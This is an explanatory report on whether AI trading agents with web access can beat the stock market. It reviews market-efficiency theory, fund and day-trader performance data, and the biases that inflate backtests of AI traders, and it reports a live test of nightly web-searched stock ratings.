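# Whether AI with Open Web Access Could Profit from Trading Stocks and Turn the Profits into Influence

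## How trading profits arise and how well people do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as web searches or orders to buy shares, and carries them out through software tools. In September 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood opened trading agents to millions of users, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). Whether such an agent could use the open web to earn more than the stock market as a whole is partly a question about AI and partly an old question about markets. Another question is whether its earnings could grow large enough to matter.

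"Advantage" here can mean an edge over other traders, which shows up as profit, or power over companies, markets or politics, which profit might help the agent or its owner to buy. An edge doesn't always bring power. Someone who reliably makes an extra 5,000 dollars a year from shares, for example, has an edge but almost no influence.

Open web access lets an agent read any public page, from company filings and news to forums and job adverts. It can also post, open accounts where a site's checks allow it, and send orders to a broker. *AI代理炒股可自主下单 投资者高枕无忧？* (孙, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Daily*, describes how Robinhood lets agents trade. The agent can spend only the money in a separate account that the user opens, and the user is notified when it trades and can cancel its permission with one tap. Robinhood warns that agents may misunderstand instructions or act on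 outdated information. Placing a trade is no longer an obstacle for an agent, so the remaining question is whether it can choose good trades.

Open web access does not give an AI agent the speed or all the information that some traders have. Some trading firms keep their computers next to the exchange's own and react within microseconds, while an agent that reads a page and reasons about it needs at least seconds. Firms also pay for licensed data, such as complete records of the orders at an exchange. Companies do not post news of their mergers on the web before the official announcement. *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* (Chague and Giovannetti, 2025) attributes individual traders' losses to institutions' advantages over them, which include the latest technology, high-frequency algorithms, privileged access to market information and teams of analysts. An AI agent might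 do the analysts' work, but web access does not provide the other advantages.

### What counts as a profit

A share price works as a collective forecast. Suppose a drug company's share will be worth 120 dollars in a year if the regulator approves its drug and 60 dollars if not, and the share now trades at 90 dollars. Leaving aside interest and payment for risk, that price implies a 50% chance of approval. A trader who has read the trial data and puts the chance at 70% values the share at 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 60 = 102 dollars, and expects to gain 12 dollars. The expected gain is real only if 70% is closer to the truth than 50%. Knowing that the drug is good is not enough, because the people who trade at 90 dollars may know it too.

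Suppose a portfolio grows from $10,000 to $11,500 in a year, a return of 15%. Investors usually compare this with the return of a benchmark index, a basket of shares set by fixed rules. The S&P 500, for example, covers about 500 large American companies, and anybody can buy the basket cheaply through an index fund. If the index returned 10%, the portfolio beat its benchmark by 5 percentage points, but that alone isn't evidence of skill.

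Part of the 5 points may come from beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the whole market. A portfolio with a beta of 1.4 typically rises 1.4% when the market rises 1%, and falls 1.4% when the market falls 1%. Suppose short-term government bills, the standard risk-free investment, paid 4%. The market then earned 6 points above the risk-free rate, and a beta of 1.4 alone would have produced a return of 4 + 1.4 × 6 = 12.4%. Alpha is the portfolio's actual return minus this 12.4%, here 2.6 points.

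A factor model takes the subtraction further. It is a regression that splits a return into alpha and exposures to the market and to known styles of investing. The version that Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, apply to each fund's monthly returns is

$$R - R_f = \alpha + b\,(R_M - R_f) + s\,\mathrm{SMB} + h\,\mathrm{HML} + m\,\mathrm{MOM} + e$$

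where $R_f$ is the risk-free rate, $R_M$ the market return and $b$ the beta. SMB is the return of small companies minus that of big ones, HML the return of shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value minus that of expensive ones, and MOM the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The last term, $e$, is the month's unexplained remainder. If the example portfolio had an exposure $s$ of 0.5 to small companies, in a year when these beat large ones by 4 points, then another 2 points of its return came from style. Alpha shrinks to 0.6 points, from an apparent lead of 5.

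Leverage, which means holding positions larger than one's own capital, is the easiest way to appear to beat the market. Someone with $10,000 borrows another $10,000 at 4% and puts it all into the index. If the index rises 10%, they gain $2,000 less $400 in interest, a 16% return on their own money. If it falls 10%, they lose 24%. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, point out that such returns take no skill or special information, since any investor can borrow and buy the index without paying a manager.

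The Sharpe ratio is harder to inflate in this way. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, usually annualized. An index that earns 6 points above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The doubled position earns 12 points with a volatility of 30%, so its ratio is still 0.4.

The cost of a trade is small, so traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. One basis point on a 10,000-dollar trade is one dollar. In Taiwan, whose day traders are discussed below, the tax on a sale was 30 basis points and the lowest commission was about 5 each way, so buying and selling 10,000 dollars of stock cost about 40 basis points, or 40 dollars. A person who did this with their whole account 250 days a year would spend about the account's full value on costs.

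### Why any profit remains

The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can earn alpha by using it. Its three forms differ in what counts as available. The weak form covers past prices, which would make studying price charts useless. The semi-strong form adds all public information, including filings, news and anything else an agent could find online. The strong form adds private information, so even company insiders could not profit from what they know.

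The semi-strong form of market efficiency matters most for an agent that reads the web. Cochrane and Moskowitz trace the standard test of it to a 1970 essay by the economist Eugene Fama. In this test, if prices reflect public information, fund managers who rely on that information should earn no abnormal return after adjustment for risk.

Taken literally, the efficient market hypothesis contradicts itself. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices could not come to reflect it. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their model has a safe asset and a risky one, whose return is $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. Any trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, such as a research budget, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. A fraction $\lambda$ of traders pay. The rest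 see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and returns are related.

When $\theta$ is high, the informed traders buy and the price goes up. If nothing else moved the price, the uninformed could infer $\theta$ from it for free. Those who had paid $c$ would then be worse off than those who had not, so they would stop paying. But once everybody has stopped, the price contains no information about $\theta$, and if $c$ is low enough, the first person to pay to learn $\theta$ makes money. So the market can't settle at prices that contain all the information or at prices that contain none.

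What rescues the market is noise. In the model the supply $x$ of the risky asset varies for reasons unrelated to its value, and the uninformed cannot see it. A high price may mean good news, or it may mean that few people happened to be selling. In real markets much of this noise comes from noise traders, people who trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, and informed traders profit at their expense. Grossman and Stiglitz show that the price tells the uninformed exactly as much as the quantity

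$$w = \theta - \frac{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where $a$ measures how strongly traders dislike risk, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the part that nobody can learn, and $\bar{x}$ is the average supply. As $\lambda$ grows, the noise term shrinks and the price gives more away. Each new informed trader therefore makes being informed less valuable, and people keep joining until paying for the information and free-riding on the price are equally attractive. At that point

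$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and $\theta$, and $n$ is the variance of $\theta$ divided by that of $\varepsilon$. The left side is the share of the learnable information that is missing from the price. With $n = 1$ and $ac = 0.05$ it comes to about 10.5%. If the cost of information falls to a tenth, it comes to about 1%.

In equilibrium, the remaining profit only just covers the cost of becoming informed, so an AI agent comes out ahead if it learns more cheaply than its rivals or learns something they do not. If everyone's costs fall together, prices become more accurate and the profit from being informed shrinks. More noise trading does not make prices less accurate for long, because it draws in more informed traders until prices are as accurate as before. Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove all of this in general, only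 for an example with normally distributed returns and one particular attitude to risk, so their reasoning applies to real markets better than their numbers do.

### Fund managers against the index

Trading better than people do is a low bar, but beating the index is hard even for professionals. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which Fama and French call equilibrium accounting. All investors together hold the whole market. Suppose it returns 10%. Passive investors, who hold the market in its own proportions, get 10% before costs. Everyone else, taken together, must then also get 10% before costs, so every dollar one active trader earns above the market return is a dollar that other active traders fall below it. After fees and trading costs, active investors as a group earn less than the market.

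Fund results look much as the arithmetic suggests. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), the regular count of active funds that trail their index, found that 67% of American large-company funds did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. Among funds for mid-sized and small companies, 74% and 69% trailed their own indexes. The large-company managers fell behind even though small companies returned 24% against 10% for the S&P 500, so a modest tilt towards small companies would have put a manager ahead. In 2025, 79% of large-company funds trailed the index, the fourth-worst result in 25 years according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the count.

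Some categories did better. In the first half of 2026, only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds investing in small companies outside the United States trailed their benchmarks. But the benchmark for the small-company funds rose just 6%, and managers could beat it by holding larger foreign companies, which returned more. A factor model would probably attribute much of that lead to investment style.

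Fees explain only part of the shortfall. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, which covers accounts that managers run for institutions, 67% of the large-company accounts trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 before fees. The publisher sells licences to its indices, so it benefits when active managers look bad. Morningstar (2026), a fund-research firm, found a similar pattern when it compared active funds with the average passive fund in each category, using data on about 9,200 funds with 29 trillion dollars. Over ten years, 75% of active funds trailed, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). Among active funds that buy large, fast-growing companies, 5% survived the decade and beat their passive rivals.

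In any period, a few managers do very well, possibly through luck. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that not one mid-sized-company fund from the top quarter of 2021 was still there at the end of five years. If chance alone set the ranks each year, only one top fund in 256 would stay in the top quarter for four more years. A result of zero is therefore roughly what chance predicts, and it is weak evidence against a small amount of skill.

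Fama and French built a better test using 3,156 American share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns, creating an artificial history in which every fund had an alpha of exactly zero. They then drew 273 months at random from this history, with repeats allowed, and estimated all the alphas again. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how many funds would look exceptional through luck alone.

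After fees, fund managers did about as well as they would have by luck alone. Fama and French compared funds by the t-statistic of alpha, which is alpha divided by its standard error. The real fund that ranked above 95% of the others scored 1.54, while the fund at the same rank in simulations where only luck separated the funds scored 1.68 on average. With fees added back, the real fund scored 2.04, so some managers do have skill, though it is modest. Fama and French's best estimate implies that about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before fees, and about one in 44 has a true alpha above 2.5%. For active funds as a whole, weighted by size, alpha was close to zero before fees and between −0.8% and −1.0% a year after them.

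Fama and French's test may be too harsh. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, added funds with known skill to simulated data, and the test often missed them. The test draws months at random, which sometimes leaves a young fund with even fewer months than it really had. A t-statistic based on a handful of months can be extreme, so the luck-only simulations produce many high scores and skilled funds no longer stand out. An earlier method from Kosowski and colleagues errs the other way and finds skill where none exists. With the flaw in Fama and French's test corrected, the evidence falls between the two. There may be more skilled managers than Fama and French found, but the evidence does not suggest that they are common.

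### Day traders

Individuals who buy and sell within the same day do far worse than fund managers. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019), in *Day Trading for a Living?*, followed all 19,646 people who began to day trade Brazil's main stock-index future between 2013 and 2015. Quantpedia's *Retail Day Trading is an Uphill Battle* quotes the breakdown by how long they kept going:

| Days traded | People | Share with a net profit |
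|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111 | 29.8% |
| 2 to 50 | 9,978 | 15.5% |
| 51 to 100 | 3,100 | 8.9% |
| 101 to 200 | 2,738 | 6.8% |
| 201 to 300 | 1,168 | 5.4% |
| More than 300 | 1,551 | 3.0% |

The share of traders who made money declines down the table, as it does for roulette players, because luck averages out over many bets and the costs keep adding up. It should rise if practice helped, or if the losers dropped out and left the talented behind. Of the 1,551 who lasted longest, 97% lost money, 17 earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and eight earned more than a bank teller's starting pay.

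These people were betting on the direction of an index, usually with leverage, so research into single companies would have helped them little. But other groups of traders have lost money too. Chague and Giovannetti counted 968,512 individuals who day traded Brazilian futures between March 2020 and the end of 2023. These traders together lost 9.9 billion reais before costs, and financial institutions on the other side of the trades gained the same amount. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) covers 7.86 million individuals in India who traded options and futures on shares. According to Outlook Money's *Nearly 88% of retail derivatives traders incur losses even as participation cools*, 82.1% lost money before costs and 87.7% after costs in the year to March 2026. Outlook Money also reported that foreign investors and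 firms that trade their own money made profits, and that algorithmic traders took 99% of these.

Taiwan offers the best evidence on shares themselves, because researchers obtained every trade on its exchange from 1992 to 2006, with a code for each trader. *Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that day traders as a group lost money after costs in each of the 15 years. Judging by their own records, 97% of those active on a typical day could expect to lose. Among people with at least 50 days of experience, those with past losses had a 95.3% chance of day trading again within a year, compared with 96.4% for those with past profits. Grossman and Stiglitz's informed traders need people to trade against, and Taiwan had such people throughout the period.

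A small group did have an edge. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) covered about 450,000 day traders in an average year. Of the 277,000 who traded more than about US$20,000, some 20% made a profit after costs. Because a single good year may be luck, the researchers ranked traders on one year's results and measured them on the next. Only the top 4,000 or so, under 1% of all the day traders, went on to earn reliable profits. The best 500 earned 61.3 basis points a day before costs and 37.9 after, or 24.1 if they paid the highest legal commission. Traders with past losses went on to lose 28.9 basis points a day after costs.

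The winners concentrated on a few companies. They did best in small or volatile shares, which are hard to value, and around earnings announcements. They may have traded on private information or responded quickly to public information, and Barber and colleagues do not determine which. An agent limited to the open web could copy only the quick response to public information.

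## How tests of AI traders mislead

Researchers usually test an AI trader with a backtest, which replays past data and calculates what a strategy would have earned. In a live test, the agent instead trades real or simulated money before the prices that determine its results exist, so it cannot have seen them. But each trading day happens only once, so researchers cannot test a later model live on the same days. Live contests also tend to be short. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), researchers judge agents largely by leaderboard profits over hours to days.

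Backtests are cheaper and can cover years, and many published ones show AI agents beating the market. But several faults in a backtest can make an agent with no skill look like a good trader. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to remove as many of these faults as possible and measure the rest.

### News that arrives too early

Look-ahead bias occurs when a test lets the trader use information from after the moment of decision. News data can easily introduce it. American exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results shortly afterwards. Researchers often match headlines to daily closing prices by date, which pairs a headline from 16:05 with the 16:00 close. The simulated trader then reads the headline and buys at a price that was no longer available when it was published.

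Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. When 2026 headlines were matched to prices by date and trades ran from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade over 444 trades. When Wang replayed the headlines by publication time and traded from the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by date, and together made more than the rule's entire profit, but they lost an average of 8.3 when the headlines were replayed by publication time.

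Much of the price response to news is over before the next morning. In the date-joined data, shares fell a further 0.79% by the end of the day after bad earnings news, but only 0.08% when measured from the next open. Wang also looked at hourly prices for ten heavily covered companies. After news about earnings or forecasts, their shares moved 0.40% in the first hour. They moved an estimated 0.41% more by the next day's close, after costs, so a fast reader might still profit. But the sample was too small and noisy to distinguish that estimate from zero.

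Look-ahead bias can also survive a deliberate check. Wang's check replays an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked in. Wang planted four kinds of leak, including one that gave the agent the next day's return. In the 2026 runs, the check missed three of the four because it examined fixed days and the agents traded only every fifth day. Once Wang moved the check to the days when agents traded, it caught every planted leak. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) instead changes one rule of a backtest at a time, so that any jump in profit must come from that rule.

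### Models that remember the test period

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A backtest on earlier dates partly tests the model's recall of what happened, even if the timestamps are correct.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of Kodak. In July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. So if this model correctly forecasts the rise from the original headline in a backtest, that is no evidence of reasoning.

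Gao and colleagues asked the same question about many companies and dates, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. They measured recall as

$$P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

which is close to 1 when the model commits to a direction and close to 0 when it abstains. Recall was well above zero in the years before the model's cutoff in December 2023 and almost zero right after it. The model's forecasts from news also worked better where recall was strong. On average, a forecast one step more positive went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. Where recall was one standard deviation above average, the effect was about a third larger. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall no longer made a significant difference.

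Wang ran a similar probe on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, asking it to guess, without any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows of 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. But the memory did not seem to help the model trade. When Wang gave it market data, its forecasts were no better with the companies' real names than with aliases. So memory makes an old test period hard to trust, though it doesn't inflate every result.

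A model's memory of past markets can inflate published results. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reran five published agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They tested the agents on a period in 2021, when the market gained 13.8%, and one in 2024, when it gained 13.4%. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period. When the researchers altered or removed news and prices in the agents' inputs, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with recall, but it would also happen if the agents ignored their inputs.

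A drop in performance after a model's training cutoff doesn't prove that the model had memorized outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on forecasting questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the older questions, although they could not have memorized the answers. A model legitimately has more relevant information about the months near its cutoff, and this information becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the effect of memorized answers from the effects of recent information and skill. They propose using an outside reference, such as a second model whose training data does not cover the questions, or a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff.

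Even a faint memory of the outcome can badly distort a test of forecasting. Suppose a forecast made without that memory gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

Tests often hide names and dates to keep models from relying on memory, but this only partly works. In *MemTrial* (2026), models divided money between asset classes with the dates hidden. Before its training cutoff, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month, but after the cutoff it trailed by 0.10 points. Given Zhang and Stadie's result, memory may not explain all of the gap.

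### Market exposure taken for skill

Many tests rank AI traders by raw return, a measure with the same weakness for agents as for fund managers. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, the AI company StepFun and others, shows how misleading this ranking can be. Ten leading models traded the shares of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. The study hid identities and dates by using aliases for companies and day numbers for dates, including in the agents' research tools. When ten models tried to identify the companies from this material, none was right on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time.

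Replacing the stocks' names with aliases changed how the agents behaved. When one model saw the real names, it justified its purchases by citing famous brands and defensive industries, although the only market data it had received were prices and trading volumes. When it saw aliases, it cited recent returns and volatility. Without market data, it still traded if it saw real names but kept everything in cash if it saw only aliases.

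By raw return the agents looked good. Five of the ten beat the index, which gained 36.9%, and the leader, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3%. Zhu and colleagues then used a factor model to split each agent's return into a part common to all shares, a part from nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder that reflects the choice of individual shares. For the five agents that beat the index, the split in percentage points was as follows:

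| Model | Market | Style | Share selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 |

The totals in the split don't match the headline returns because the split averages several runs of each model, while the headline returns are medians. The important column is selection, which shows that nine of the ten agents lost money through their choice of shares. The tenth gained 0.2 points in more than two years, which is best read as zero. GPT-5.5 came second by raw return but sixth by selection. The agents tended to hold volatile shares that had recently risen, a style that was profitable in this period.

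The study did not test the value of reading the web, because the agents saw no news or company filings. It shows that an agent can beat an index by a wide margin without any skill at picking shares.

Holding few shares can make an agent look better than it is, too. In 2022 a fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 18.6%, and all six of Wang's models lost less on average. They had only 44% of their money in shares on an average day, so they would have lost less whatever they picked. They weren't good at choosing when to hold cash either. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

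### Stock lists made of today's survivors

Testing an agent on today's best-known companies uses knowledge of the future, because the list leaves out companies that shrank or went bankrupt. This is called survivorship bias, and Wang's own benchmark has it. An equal investment in each of its 56 large companies would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund, but nobody could have known at the start of 2020 which companies would be large in 2026. Using such a list makes even bad decisions look good. Twenty trading days after a trade, the shares the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the fund, and the shares they had sold were 0.94% ahead.

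The choice of companies can also mislead in subtler ways. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to FinCon, a system whose developers considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test, because it depends on how many articles later appeared about each company.

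*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a test of how published gains change on a fairer list of shares. The paper tests two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, whose developers had reported results on five or six shares over about six months. FINSABER covers 2004 to 2024 and draws its shares from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market.

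Some of the gains shrank even when the tests were rerun over the original period. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. In the rerun, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results are still good, since Tesla's share price fell 20.5% in those months. But on Microsoft, where holding the share returned 21.2%, FinMem with GPT-4o mini lost 7.1%.

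The advantage disappeared in tests covering two decades. When FINSABER picked five shares at random for each test window, buying and holding them earned an average of 6.7% a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. Both agents were too cautious in years when the market rose strongly, and they did worse than buying and holding in years when it fell sharply. Neither had a statistically significant alpha. The highest estimate was 6.6% a year, for FinAgent trading shares that had recently risen, but chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

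GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of those two decades, and Li, Kim and colleagues did not correct for this. That knowledge should have helped the agents, but they still fell behind. The models are now old, so the study is better evidence about six-month tests on well-known shares than about what a 2026 model can do.

### A single short run

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random parts of a run. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. One run of GPT-5.6 Luna gained 16.1% in that period, ahead of the S&P 500 fund's 12.1%, while another gained 1.5%. A developer who ran the model once and got 16.1% could have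 published an impressive result without any sign that luck had played a part.

Developers can also run many versions of an agent and keep the best, which, like the lucky fund manager, may have succeeded by chance. Trying another version costs far less than starting another fund. Xu and colleagues found, for example, that FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that produced the highest return in the test period itself. The developers repeated the experiment five times, but repetition cannot correct for a setting chosen using the test results.

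An agent that does its own research can make the same mistake. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents simulated samples of monthly returns and eight possible predictors. In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors was related to the returns. The agents still reported a winning forecast in 16% to 44% of these samples, depending on the model. A conventional statistical test, adjusted for the number of predictors tried, gave a false positive in 8%.

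Liu then added one sentence telling the three commercial agents to report success only if the evidence passed a 5% significance threshold after accounting for everything they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. When a weak predictor did exist, Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 45% of samples, down from 74%, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 6%, down from 59%.

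### What 91 runs of rta-bench-1 found

Wang tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on three periods in the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth market close, a model received prices and indicators for the 56 companies, the state of its portfolio, and up to three headlines per company from the previous 72 hours. It replied with orders, and the simulator filled them at the next open and deducted trading costs. Each portfolio began with 100,000 dollars, could hold up to ten stocks, and could not borrow or bet on falling prices. Most models traded each period with the companies' real names and again with aliases.

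None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the median run, exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent in 2020 and 2026.

A year of returns is a small sample, so Wang also examined 9,101 individual purchases and sales. For each one, a program replaced the share 1,000 times with a random share from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Because the random shares come from the same list of survivors, this comparison also removes most of the advantage the list gives.

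The agents did use the news. All five models that traded more than a few times favoured companies with the most positive headlines, but a company's news score had almost no relation to its return over the following week (rank correlation 0.004). Wang then removed the headlines for two of the models and compared 18 pairs of runs. Returns were 0.3 percentage points lower without headlines, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher. Giving the agents another company's headlines made no measurable difference either. The experiment therefore found no measurable benefit from headlines, but the interval is wide enough that a small benefit of two or three points per period remains possible.

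The lack of a significant alpha in any single run is weaker evidence against a real edge than it sounds. The standard error of one run's alpha was about 7.2% a year, and an estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so the test could easily miss a real edge below about 14% a year. Going by Fama and French's estimates for fund managers, it would also miss almost any skilled human professional.

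The average over all runs is a stronger test, because lucky and unlucky errors partly cancel. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error of their average would be 7.2 divided by the square root of 91, or about 0.75% a year. But runs of the same model in the same months tend to share the same luck, so Wang treated the 18 combinations of model and period as the units, which gave a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1% a year. That interval rules out an average edge of even 1% a year, though it is probably somewhat too narrow, because all 18 combinations share just three markets. Even if the six models have no edge on average, one of them could, particularly since three had only one seed per period.

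More importantly, Wang tested only models ranging from a very small one to mid-size commercial ones, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. The agents traded weekly, in very large companies whose prices adjust to news quickly. They had no tools, so they could not look up anything beyond the few headlines they were given. Researchers have also run a test closer to open web access, letting a model search the web about the companies in the Russell 1000, a broad index of large American companies. Wang's 91 runs are good evidence that small and mid-size models gain little from reading a few headlines about very large companies once a week.

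### What a convincing test needs

Xu and colleagues checked 18 published studies of AI trading systems for these faults. None fully documented trading costs, when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the shares, or how they settled on the final version of the agent. Without that documentation, readers cannot tell whether a result reflects skill or error. In one reproduction of a system called TradingAgents, trading costs alone cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. Many tests were also short. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or more.

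A convincing test would need:

- a publication time for every piece of information, and trades at prices that were still available after the agent had read it;
- dates after the model's training cutoff or, for earlier dates, hidden identities together with a direct probe of the model's memory;
- a list of shares fixed before the test period begins, which keeps companies that later fail;
- returns after costs, with alpha and its margin of error, and a comparison with random picks from the same list;
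- many runs in both rising and falling markets, of a version that the developers chose before they saw the results.

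## What AI can learn about stocks from the public web

A trader can profit from a forecast only if it is better than the one already reflected in the share price. In a study first published in 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang found early evidence that a chatbot could make such forecasts. They showed OpenAI's models news about companies and asked whether it was good or bad for the shares. For another day or two, prices kept drifting in the direction GPT-4 had indicated. Buying shares with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. The drift was strongest in small companies and after bad news.

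Trading costs would have exceeded that profit for most investors. The strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day, so it has to sell the shares it owns and buy new ones, and also close its bets against shares and open new ones. That is four trades a day for every dollar on each side. At 10 basis points a trade, they cost 40 basis points, more than the strategy earned. It could be profitable only for traders with very low costs, such as market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell shares all day.

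Lopez-Lira and Tang also chose what the models read, whereas an agent on the open web has to find the relevant pages itself and decide which to believe.

### A score for every large company, every night

In January 2026 Chen and Pu reported a live test of a leading American model. From April 2025, after the American market closed and before it opened again, they asked the model about every company in the Russell 1000, which covers about 93% of the value of the American stock market. They used the latest version on its ordinary chat website, with web search switched on. The model chose its own search queries and read news sites and posts on X, then forecast prices and earnings and rated each share from −5 to +5 for periods between one day and one year. By January 2026 the test had produced about 156,000 sets of answers.

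Chen and Pu ranked the companies by their one-day rating and calculated the return from holding the top 20 from one morning's opening price to the next, with more money in the larger companies. This portfolio gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. After a factor model removed market and style exposures, the portfolio had an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46, and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, according to the text of the paper. That alpha adds up to about 46% over a year, while Fama and French's estimates suggest that few fund managers achieve even 2.5%.

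Because the test was live, the model could not have remembered the outcomes or found them online. Trading costs would not have cancelled out the result either, at least for a small account. The model replaced 57% of its 20 companies on an average day, but the gap between the buying and selling price of these shares averaged only 1.6 basis points. Paying that gap in full on every purchase and every sale would have cost about 2 basis points a day. Trading large sums would also move the prices.

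Any skill the model had was limited to its highest-ranked shares. Alpha was 18.8 basis points a day for the top 10 shares, 15.8 for the top 50 and 11.8 for the top 100, and shares ranked much lower showed no pattern. The 20 lowest-rated shares did not do significantly worse than the factor model predicted (their alpha was −12.9 basis points a day, with a t-statistic of −1.02). Chen and Pu suggest that companies publicise good news clearly and obscure bad news, so the web is a better guide to winners than to losers. But the estimate for the bottom 20 is too noisy to rule out an edge as large as the one at the top. The explanation also fits poorly with Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that drift was stronger after bad news.

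Over all companies and days, the correlation between the one-day rating and the next day's return was 0.00. This rules out a broad ability to rank companies, but the top 20 could still include a few good picks. They are only one in fifty of the stocks, and a stock's daily return typically varies by about 3%, so an extra 0.18% return on them would raise the overall correlation by roughly 0.003, which rounds to zero.

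### How solid the 18 basis points are

Chen and Pu's paper contains two sets of results. Its regression tables give an alpha of 33.4 basis points a day, with a t-statistic of 2.96 and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23, while the other set gives an alpha of 18.4. The figures for the top 10, top 50 and top 100 also differ between the two sets. The most likely cause is that parts of the paper come from different versions. For example, the regressions use 158 days, but the fractions in a table of how often each company made the top 20 fit 173 days.

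The lower figures look more trustworthy. The regression table gives the portfolio an average return of 0.370% a day above the risk-free rate, which compounds to more than 70% over 158 days. The reported gain of about 50% fits the 18.4 basis points much better.

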